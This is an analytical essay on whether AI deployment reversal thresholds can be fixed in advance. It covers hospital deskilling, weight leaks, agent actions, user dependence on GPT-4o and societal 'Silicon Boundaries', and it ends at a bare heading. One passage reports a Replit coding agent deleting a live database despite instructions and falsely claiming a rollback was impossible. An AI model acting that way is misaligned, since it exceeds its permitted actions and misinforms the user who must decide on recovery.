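# Can irreversibility thresholds for AI deployment be fixed in advance, or must they depend on context?

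## What an irreversibility threshold is, and what "fixed in advance" can mean

An irreversibility threshold is a limit meant to make someone halt or reverse the deployment of an AI system while they still can. Many deployments hardly need one. A shop that dislikes its new chatbot can switch it off and put its staff back on the phones. Other deployments change the organisation around them, and after a while switching off the system no longer restores the old way of working. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether anyone can set these limits before deployment, or whether the limits must depend on where the system runs and what happens around it.

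Suppose a breast cancer screening hospital, where two radiologists read every mammogram, wants an AI system to take over much of the reading. The case for this is decent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 participants in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some managers would like to go further. The head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the biggest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that it could replace many of its radiologists with AI if regulation allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

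Suppose the hospital goes ahead and uses the saved hours to cut its spending on salaries. It does not replace the radiologists who retire, and those who stay rarely read a mammogram without the AI's marks on it. Three years later, a software update makes the system miss a certain kind of tumour. By then there may be nobody to hand the work back to. The time to stop was earlier, while the system was working well and radiologists were leaving. Nobody there had much reason to stop then, so someone would have had to set the stopping point beforehand.

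It is often unclear who that someone is. British manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor how their devices perform after sale, while the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) assigns local monitoring to the hospital department, which should name a person responsible for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American medical device regulator, include a plan for surveillance after deployment, though individual hospitals may have their own plans for the rest. Stanford HAI's brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes many radiology tools as arriving with so little monitoring that clinicians must work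 out for themselves which outputs to trust.

### The point of no return and the reversal trigger

The hospital's story involves both a point of no return and a reversal trigger, which are easy to confuse. The *point of no return* is the state of the world after which nobody can undo the deployment without unacceptable harm or expense. The hospital might reach it when too few practised readers remain to run the service without the AI. This point exists whether or not anyone has written it down, and the hospital may discover it only by trying to go back. A *reversal trigger* is a decision rule that people choose, and may choose badly. It requires a stated action when an *indicator*, the quantity people watch to tell how near the point of no return is, reaches a written value.

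A trigger has to come far enough before the point of no return to cover the *lead time*, which is how long it takes to notice that the indicator has reached the trigger, decide what to do, and carry out the reversal. Suppose the hospital needs eight practised readers to screen unaided, loses one every three months, and needs nine months to spot the problem, agree on a response and recruit. A trigger at eight readers is too late, because the hospital will be down to five by the time the recruits arrive. The trigger has to be at least eleven, and higher if departures might speed up.

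Writers on the subject often use "threshold" both for a point of no return and for a rule about when to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a conceptual paper, proposes a "reversibility threshold" in the first sense, beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by their normal processes. The paper says this point varies with how fast AI capabilities grow, how deeply institutions have delegated, and how the loss of capacity spreads across their layers. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out writing a trigger, just as engineers post a weight limit on an old bridge even though the load that would break it varies with rust and temperature.

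### Degrees of irreversibility

"Cannot be undone" is ambiguous. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon never gets the working hours back. Used this way, the word cannot distinguish some losses from others. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein extended the discussion to public health and medical practice and still found the idea "poorly defined".

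Some deployments are impossible to undo. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Other deployments could be reversed, but at a cost people would not pay. *Policy myopia* describes a case of this kind, in which rebuilding human expertise would take investments so large and sustained that they would compete with spending on the AI systems themselves, and institutions would rationally decline. Some reversals would work but take too long to be useful. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of how societies lose abilities that they delegate to AI, gives an extreme example, in which a decade of delegation takes centuries of sustained practice without AI to repair. That number comes from the model's equations and nobody has observed anything like it, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. The hospital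 faces a milder form of this problem, since training a radiologist takes years and patients need care in the meantime.

Cost and delay both depend on circumstances. A hospital that can borrow readers from its neighbours can lose more of its own before it is unable to go back, and a rich board can afford to go back when a poor one could not. So what counts as an "acceptable cost" depends on a judgement about how much the ability to go back is worth. Once someone has made that judgement, whether the hospital has passed the point is again a question of fact.

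Economists use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein argues that regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay for it, and he compares it with options in finance, such as the right to abandon a project at a fixed price. The hospital buys something similar when it keeps radiologists in practice whom it does not strictly need this year. Paying them lets it carry out a *rollback*, which means withdrawing the system or returning to an earlier version or procedure.

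### The five parts of a threshold

A usable threshold needs more than a number. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework in use at Stanford Health Care whose monitoring plans specify which metrics staff should measure, when they should review them, who must act when a metric changes, and what that person must do. Add an explicit value and a rule for changing the plan, and the result is a complete threshold. The mammography hospital could fill in the five parts like this, with invented numbers:

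| Part | Question it answers | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What do we watch? | The share of known cancers that radiologists find in old scans when they read without the AI |
| Value | How far is too far? | Five percentage points below the share before the AI arrived |
| Required action | What must then happen? | Two radiologists read every new scan again until the share recovers |
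| Decider | Who declares the trigger reached and orders the action? | The clinical director, on the report of a named monitoring lead |
| Revision rule | Who may change the other parts, and when? | The governance board, once a year and after every software update, with written reasons |

A hospital can most easily go wrong in choosing the *indicator*. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, along with the tool's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. These are sensible measures of whether the tool is failing, but they reveal much less about whether the hospital could manage without it. The disagreement rate might even mislead, because radiologists who have come to rely on the AI will presumably disagree with it less, so the rate would look better as the hospital neared the point of no return. Testing clinicians without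 the AI avoids this problem. The College's sample audit already includes a "shadow mode", in which the AI runs but clinicians do not see its results, and a hospital could repeat this for a few sessions each year after launch.

As an example of a threshold value, the College says that a rise in disagreement over collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. It gives no basis for the 8%, and it tells departments to define their own escalation thresholds in proportion to clinical risk and workload.

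Without a *required action*, crossing the value has no set consequence. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for rules that software can read and apply while an AI agent runs, gives an example from clinical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Detectors fire if the system's confidence falls below 0.8 or if any vital sign is missing, and certain events, such as the system issuing a diagnosis by itself, trigger a "backout plan". A clinical governance board reviews the arrangement every 14 days. The example shows that all the parts fit into one short document, but there is no record of how the plan performs in a working hospital. The required action need not be full withdrawal. In a hypothetical case from the College, a triage tool not approved for children fails to prioritise a child's brain scan, and the department keeps the tool for adults while moving every child's head scan to the top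 of the list.

The *decider* matters because the person closest to the numbers may also be the person who needs the savings to meet a budget. The *revision rule* is easy to leave out, but without one, people either keep an obsolete limit or quietly ignore it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), a synthesis of guidance on health systems, recommends re-evaluation at intervals set beforehand and a plan for safely removing a system that starts to fail. Where nobody can monitor a changing system, it suggests a "sunset" clause, under which the licence lapses after a short period unless the system passes validation again. A *re-review* is a scheduled or event-driven reconsideration of a threshold's indicator, value or action.

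### Three senses of "fixed"

People who argue over whether thresholds can be "fixed in advance" may use the phrase to mean *uniform* (the same value everywhere), *written beforehand* (before the deployment starts) or *permanent* (never revised). A threshold can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, the hospital wrote its table before the launch, but it chose a value specific to itself and expects to change it.

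Two colonoscopy studies illustrate why the value might have to be local. Sánchez reports a before-and-after study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in 5,013 colonoscopies performed by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. The studies differ in design and in what they counted, and neither is large enough to settle whether AI erodes skill in general.

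In the Norwegian data, the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm ranged from 11.6% to 46.2% across doctors before the AI was introduced, in part because they saw different patients. If a uniform rule had required withdrawing the AI whenever unaided detection dropped below 25%, four of the thirteen doctors would have been below the threshold before they had used the AI, while the best performer could have lost more than twenty percentage points without reaching it. A clinic can avoid both problems by measuring each doctor's rate first and setting an allowable fall from it, which still fixes the threshold before deployment.

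A permanent threshold can fail even at a single site. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that a routine upgrade of mammography software tripled the share of scans that an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly 50%, until staff recalibrated the tool for the new version. The cut-off involved was the tool's own, not a reversal trigger, but a reversal trigger based on the same images would have become outdated on the same day.

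So the two sides of the debate may be denying different things. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that defining limits beforehand helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. This supports setting limits early but doesn't require everyone to set the same ones. In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs, a research partner, says the thresholds at which AI destabilises a society "are not fixed", since strong institutions push them outwards and weak ones bring them closer. His claim counts against uniform and permanent limits, but it concerns the point of no return, and he could accept the hospital's table without contradiction.

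Still, the disagreement is about more than words. If someone believes that nobody can know before a deployment which indicator will matter, they are denying that the hospital can fill in the top row of the table, and careful definitions will not answer that objection.

### Related thresholds and the positions in the debate

AI policy already uses several other kinds of threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe thresholds in general as predefined values above which additional safety measures are needed.

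- A *compute threshold* is a number of operations used in training a model; the EU's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.
- A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do, usually paired with the safeguards that it then requires.
- A *risk threshold* sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, as when American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.
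- A *red line* is a limit that no safeguard makes it acceptable to cross.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some readers take "capability threshold" to cover the capability alone, without the safeguards, and that "red line" has no universally accepted definition. Companies often put such limits into an *if-then commitment*, a promise made in advance to apply a stated safeguard or to halt if a stated condition is met.

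An irreversibility threshold differs from other thresholds in its purpose, and any of these measures could in principle serve that purpose. But compute and capability are properties of a model, and the same model can be easy to withdraw from one hospital and nearly impossible to withdraw from another.

One view is that irreversibility thresholds should be written before deployment and be binding afterwards. Another is that they depend so heavily on the setting that people close to a deployment must set them as it unfolds. There are three options in between. A regulator could fix a formula and let each site put in its own numbers. It could write *tiered triggers*, each requiring a stronger action than the last. Or it could start with a provisional threshold and bind everyone to reviewing it periodically.

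## How an AI deployment becomes hard to undo

A reversal trigger only helps if it comes before the point of no return, so whoever writes one needs some idea of how a deployment becomes irreversible. This can happen in at least four ways: someone copies the model, an AI agent does something that nobody can undo, people lose the skill to do the work themselves, or users and institutions come to depend on the system. The mammography hospital has to worry mostly about lost skill and dependence, while an AI company has to worry about all four.

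### Copying the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everybody at once. It loses that power once the weights are copied to a computer it doesn't control. Its options are then much the same whether it published the weights or someone stole them.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, which could get download pages removed but couldn't delete the copies that people had already made.

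Older dangerous technologies gave people more time to react. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that nuclear energy, heavy industry and pharmaceuticals spread slowly even after people knew how to build them, because they needed physical plants and specialised staff. They describe this friction as a ratio, the cost of reliably carrying out a decision divided by the cost of generating it, and argue that the ratio tends to fall for AI because software is so cheap to copy. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements, though the point about copying hardly needs any.

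A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If the owner caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at a thousandth of that speed, the same theft takes about nine days, which might be long enough for someone to notice. Outgoing traffic is therefore a reasonable indicator of theft, provided the cap is in place before the theft begins.

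Publishing a model's weights becomes irreversible at the moment of release, so no later measurement can warn the company in time. Download counts only show how widely the model has spread since then. Before release, the company has to measure what the model can do and what it could do if someone retrained it to ignore its safeguards.

A publisher that regrets releasing a model can stop issuing updates and ask hosting companies to stop serving it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so if the big cloud companies refused to host them, most hobbyists couldn't run them, at least until hardware got cheaper. Limiting the use of existing copies may be very valuable, but it doesn't delete them.

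None of this makes publishing weights a bad idea, since most published models never do anything that would make their developers want to withdraw them. Of the four processes, release is the easiest to write a trigger for, because the point of no return comes at a known moment, which the company chooses, and is the same in every country and hospital. People can still disagree about how capable a model has to be before nobody should publish it.

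### Actions that an agent takes

An AI agent acts through other software, for instance by running commands or sending messages, while a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent's mistakes can become irreversible in seconds. Whether they do depends a lot on the software around it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between the databases developers experiment on and the ones their customers use.

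The same command would have permanently destroyed the records in a system without backups, and for a while Lemkin didn't know whether his system had them. An agent's own account of whether its action is reversible is very weak evidence, and an untested backup isn't much better. If I ran such a system, I would trust the date when somebody last restored the data successfully.

Backups can't undo other kinds of action. A bank can sometimes recall a payment if someone reports it quickly enough, but a cryptocurrency transfer involves no bank that could recall it. A company can delete a post, but it can't make people forget what they read. If an agent leaks a password, someone can change it so that the leaked one no longer works, but there is no similar fix when it leaks a patient's diagnosis.

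Official guidance on rollback mostly covers how to restore the system, with less on how to reverse what the system has already done. Under the Australian government's *Statement 36*, agencies should shift traffic gradually between old and new versions, and revert automatically to the last stable version when a pre-defined critical failure occurs. A human analyses any other failure and decides what to do. Agencies should also safeguard data and limit its corruption. But reverting an agent to an earlier version does not recover money it has already sent.

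A natural response is to bar AI systems from executing irreversible decisions without outside review, as Shu and Wei propose. They define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political, and give examples such as shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing self-propagating code. They also present a theorem that humans keep control if AI systems follow this rule, have no direct control of critical resources, and cannot expand their own powers without approval. The proof never calculates how much control either side has, so the theorem more or less restates its conditions and works better as a design rule.

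The same design rule can apply everywhere, but the list of actions it covers has to vary. Deleting a database belongs on the list at a company without backups and perhaps not at a company that tests its backups every week. If those backups quietly stop working, deletion belongs on the list there too, but nobody finds out until they need to restore the data.

The number of actions matters as well. If each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss and the agent takes *N* independent actions, the chance of at least one such loss is

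1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000 and a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one irreversible loss is then about 10% on the first day and about 50% by the end of the first week. Shu and Wei use the formula to argue that organisations mistake a low error rate for a low risk. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. With the same average error rate, losses would then fall on fewer days but be much worse on those days. In either case, a company should count how many actions its agents take without a tested way to undo them, and how often those actions go wrong.

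### Loss of skill

Skill loss is slower, and the evidence for it is much more disputed. Most of the worry comes from the Polish study that Sánchez describes, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

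Four Polish centres installed an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a randomised trial. The system switched itself on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while people got used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

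The doctors' unaided detection rate fell six points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). After adjustment for patient differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on.

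There is good reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study adjusts for age and sex, but it lacks a recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

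The examinations done *with* the AI support the same objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the AI helps and the patients were alike, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overrated AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. That might explain why the AI looked good next to unaided examinations from the same months, but it doesn't easily explain why doctors with the AI did no better than they used to do without it. After adjustment, though, the difference between the assisted examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not statistically significant, so this objection isn't conclusive either.

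The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they had been highest before the AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but these are too rare to conclude much from the study's data. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

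Even if the fall was real, the study can't show that it was hard to undo, because the doctors were still using the AI on other days throughout. Pedersen and colleagues tested the Norwegian doctors after the AI had been removed and found no loss. They suggest this is because any effect of using the AI may fade once it is gone. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

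The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it sounds, however. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm were 7% lower after the AI period than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. Their original rate was 28.3%, so the interval covers anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. That includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

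This makes unaided detection hard to use as an indicator. By the standard formula, a clinic needs around 800 unaided examinations before the AI is introduced and another 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall. An average Polish centre in the study did about 160 unaided examinations in three months, so it would need well over a year to collect the second batch. A hospital can get results sooner by testing its doctors on old cases with known answers, as the mammography hospital does in its table. It can also count the staff who are practised at working without the AI, which takes an afternoon.

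What it takes to reverse a deployment depends on what has been lost. If doctors have become inattentive, a few weeks of working without the AI may be enough. If they have retired, the hospital has to recruit replacements, and if every hospital in the country has lost its doctors this way, someone has to train new ones.

### The enrichment paradox model

The argument that skill loss could become permanent comes mostly from theory. *The enrichment paradox* describes it with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to the equation

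d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first half of the equation describes learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). They learn faster when they already know something (*H*) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small number *ε* stands for whatever lets people start again from nearly nothing, such as schools and manuals. The second half describes forgetting, which happens at a rate set by *β* and increases with delegation.

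Delegation has its own equation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability, and *D̄* is the average level of delegation around a person. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and they also copy each other. The parameters *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two motives.

As long as *K* is below 1, this system has two stable states, and a society's starting point determines which one it reaches. People are either fully capable and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. Once *K* reaches 1, the capable state is no longer stable.

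The paper's best-known number, a critical capability *K\** of about 0.85, comes from a simulation of 100 people with some randomness added, not from these equations. It marks the AI capability at which human capability drops most steeply. Human capability ends at 0.594 when *K* is 0.85 and at 0.162 when *K* is 0.90. The "paradox" of the title is that a small improvement in the AI produces a collapse in human capability.

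The modellers report that *K\** stays between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the settings for learning, forgetting, adoption, social pressure and the breadth of tasks that the AI covers. But every simulated person starts with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them on the first day, and they begin to delegate. The reported tests of *K\** do not vary that starting value, although the outcome in the model depends on it. A workforce that started at 0.95 might well have a different threshold.

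Recovery is slow in the model because people learn more slowly when they have less skill. When skill (*H*) is close to zero, the learning term shrinks to about *α* times *ε*, which is 0.0005 per time unit at the paper's baseline settings. Forgetting, by contrast, is fastest when skill is highest. At full delegation, a fully skilled workforce loses half its capability in about 23 time units.

The supplement says that recovering from nothing to half capability takes about 2,000 time units, even with all AI removed. Solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Dividing 1 by the starting rate gives 2,000, but that ignores the acceleration. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 time units, which matches the equation for a recovery that starts at 1% capability. So the claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to repair does not follow from the model. Recovery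 takes three or four times as long as losing the first half of capability, which is bad, but a government could plan for it.

The delegation equation creates a worse trap. While a better AI is available, people who have lost their skill keep delegating, and they learn nothing if they delegate everything. Recovery in the model requires someone to take the AI away or force people to practise. In simulations with an AI at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided leaves their capability at 0.305 instead of 0.159, which is 92% higher but still low. Bringing them above half capability takes a 40% requirement. The recovery time also falls to 28 units if *ε* is 0.25 instead of 0.01, which is an argument for keeping training programmes running even when few people seem to need them.

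Very little of this rests on data. The modellers estimated forgetting rates from one observation in each of four fields, and a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to pass through one point. For medicine they used the Polish study and treated the whole fall in detection as lost skill, so every objection to that study also applies to the model. They also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and it matched well with only three parameters. But they acknowledge that this cannot establish a cause, and much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. They say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold, and that *K\** is a hypothesis.

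This threshold would be a poor one to write into a rule today. The modellers estimate *K* by dividing AI scores on four tests by expert human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold. GPT-4's result on one of the tests, the American bar exam, is contested, and a lower estimate of it reduces the average to 0.83, below the threshold. Every later model in their table is well above it, so a rule based on this measure would have taken effect years ago in every profession at once, whether or not anybody there had stopped practising.

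### Dependence of users and institutions

People can also depend on an AI system without losing any skill, because they have built their work or habits around it. OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o, long the main model in ChatGPT, are a well-documented case.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had told it they needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred the way GPT-4o talked. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the time of the first shutdown, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which draws on a report in Wired. In more than a third of the posts, users treated the chatbot as more than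 a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion.

OpenAI gave in to protests the first time it tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its second attempt succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave on 13 February, and it kept to that date despite another wave of protest. Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and one of them credited the model with a "renewed will to live", according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. A petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

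Organisations got more time than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface kept the base version after that. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October, along with some models that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). The rest of GPT-4o is due to be shut down on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Digital Matters is a small trade site, so the last two dates deserve some caution. If they are right, the withdrawal will have taken about seventeen months from the first attempt.

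OpenAI could have switched the model off on any day of those seventeen months, because it had the weights and ran the servers. Doing so seems to have become less disruptive over that time. Users had time to move, and OpenAI says it used their complaints to improve the personality of later models and to add ways to customise how ChatGPT responds. So dependence on a model doesn't have to grow until the model can't be withdrawn. A developer whose first attempt at withdrawal fails can still succeed after giving users a period of notice.

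OpenAI justified the second withdrawal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. But free users had lost access to the model in August, so if OpenAI counted them, the share among people who could choose it was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a very large number of people. The share also doesn't measure how badly the remaining users would take the loss, which had surprised the company the first time. A short trial withdrawal, announced beforehand, would measure that more directly.

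Institutions may find it harder to give up an AI system than this example suggests. To explain why, Shu and Wei assume that an organisation sends its tasks to whichever system offers the most quality for its cost, plus a bonus for how well the system fits with everything else the organisation uses. That bonus grows with use, so a better rival can lose to the system already in place, whose advantage grows the longer it stays. This is a standard argument about technology in general, and Shu and Wei don't test it on AI. But it suggests that a hospital should track how many other systems rely on the AI's output and how long it would take to replace the AI in each of them.

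Whether a withdrawal can be reversed also depends on who wants to reverse it. OpenAI could reverse its retirement of GPT-4o, and did so in August 2025. A user who loved the model can't restore it, nor can a firm restore a fine-tuned version that OpenAI has shut off. If OpenAI had published the weights, users and firms could have kept the model indefinitely, and OpenAI could never have withdrawn it.

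### The four processes side by side

| Process | Speed | Indicator | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of weights | Immediate on publication; minutes to days for a theft | Before publication, tests of what the model can do; against theft, outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights | None for existing copies; publishers and hosting companies can only limit further use |
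| Actions by an agent | Seconds | Number of actions without a tested way back; date of the last successful restore | Backups, payment recalls and corrections, where they exist |
| Loss of skill | Possibly months, on disputed evidence; years where staff retire | Performance without the AI; number of practised staff | Unaided practice, recruitment and training |
| Dependence of users and institutions | Months to years | Reaction to a trial withdrawal; number of other systems that rely on the AI; time needed to replace it | Notice, a good replacement and, if need be, temporary restoration |

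## The case that thresholds must depend on the setting

Whether anyone can still undo a deployment depends on much more than the AI system. The mammography hospital has to act while it still has eleven practised readers, so that eight are left when its recruits arrive nine months later. A second hospital, identical except that its neighbours would lend it three readers in an emergency, could wait until it had eight. A rural hospital that loses a reader every two months and needs eighteen months to recruit has to act at seventeen. If a regulator told all three to act at eleven, the second hospital would act nine months earlier than it needed to, and the rural hospital would have two readers left when its recruits arrived.

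The general argument goes like this:

1. Where the point of no return lies depends on the safeguards around a system, the alternatives to it and the institutions that run it.
2. These differ between settings, and they change over time.
3. A reversal trigger has to come before the point of no return, but not so early that people give up a useful system for nothing.
4. So any single value will be too lax in some places and too strict in others.

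Stopping too early can do harm. AI-supported reading found more cancers in the Swedish screening trial, so a hospital that gave up such a system needlessly would presumably miss some cancers it would otherwise have found.

The argument clearly applies to lost skill and dependence, where conditions do change. Suppose the neighbouring hospitals buy the same AI and lay off their own readers. They will have nobody to lend, and the city hospital's trigger will go back up to eleven although nothing inside the hospital has changed. The argument doesn't cover every deployment, though. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, however good the local safeguards are.

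### Silicon Boundaries

The most ambitious version of the argument is about whole societies. In March 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs published the first report of a three-year programme on Silicon Boundaries. In *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, Thomä and Caldecott define these as thresholds past which the societal instability added by AI and related technologies outweighs their benefits. They sort the boundaries into nine categories: information integrity, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, physical and mental health, security and the state's monopoly on violence, financial stability, rights and consent, and the environment.

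The project's first report listed more than thirty boundaries, and its web page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, now lists 45. The project is still working on the numerical limits. In one chart, Thomä and Caldecott compare 1.5°C of global warming with quantities that might play the same role for AI (screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power), with question marks in place of the AI limits.

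Their central claim is that these boundaries move. They move outwards, allowing a society to absorb more AI, when it regulates better, teaches people digital skills, keeps its institutions strong and gives people something to do away from screens. They move inwards when institutions weaken, regulation falls behind, or companies design products to exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to Jakob Thomä, the boundaries also affect one another, and crossing one can make the next easier to cross.

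A Silicon Boundary is defined by costs and benefits, so crossing one need not be irreversible. A society could cross the boundary for loneliness, for example, and later come back. Thomä and Caldecott claim only that crossing triggers irreversible change "in some cases". A few of their examples directly concern irreversibility, such as AI agents that run on a blockchain, where there is no single place to switch them off.

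The project hasn't yet shown that the boundaries differ between societies. The project page states this as fact, but Thomä and Caldecott list it as an open question in their report. They based the categories on workshops, interviews and a literature review, and have not compared countries. Their better-supported point is that we learn little from the amount of computing, because a society might reasonably want less of it for personal screen time and more for healthcare. That is some reason to set limits by use, whether or not they also vary by country.

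### The comparison with climate change

Thomä and Caldecott modelled Silicon Boundaries on planetary boundaries, which are environmental limits. Thomä says the crucial difference is that Silicon Boundaries are not fixed, whereas climate science has relatively clear physical thresholds, such as 1.5 or 2 degrees of warming, that cannot be negotiated.

Governments negotiated the 1.5-degree limit on warming in the 2015 Paris Agreement, after small island states pressed for something stricter than 2 degrees. Nobody thinks the climate changes fundamentally at exactly that point. The physical thresholds are also uncertain. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland ice sheet starts to collapse at about 1.5 degrees of warming, but they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 degrees, which the world has already passed, to 3 degrees.

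The planetary boundaries were choices too. When Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009, they thought the dangerous level of carbon dioxide lay between 350 and 550 parts per million, and they chose the cautious end, 350, as the boundary. Other boundaries are more controversial. In 2018, the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that there is no good evidence for a global tipping point in biodiversity.

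Part of Thomä's contrast still holds. The temperature at which an ice sheet collapses doesn't depend on how well anyone governs, while a society's tolerance for AI does. This makes the societal boundary harder to estimate, because people may respond to a warning by changing the conditions that determine it. But the climate example doesn't support avoiding numerical thresholds, since scientists who were unsure where the danger began still set a number, and chose a low one to allow for their uncertainty.

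### The "reversibility threshold" for institutions

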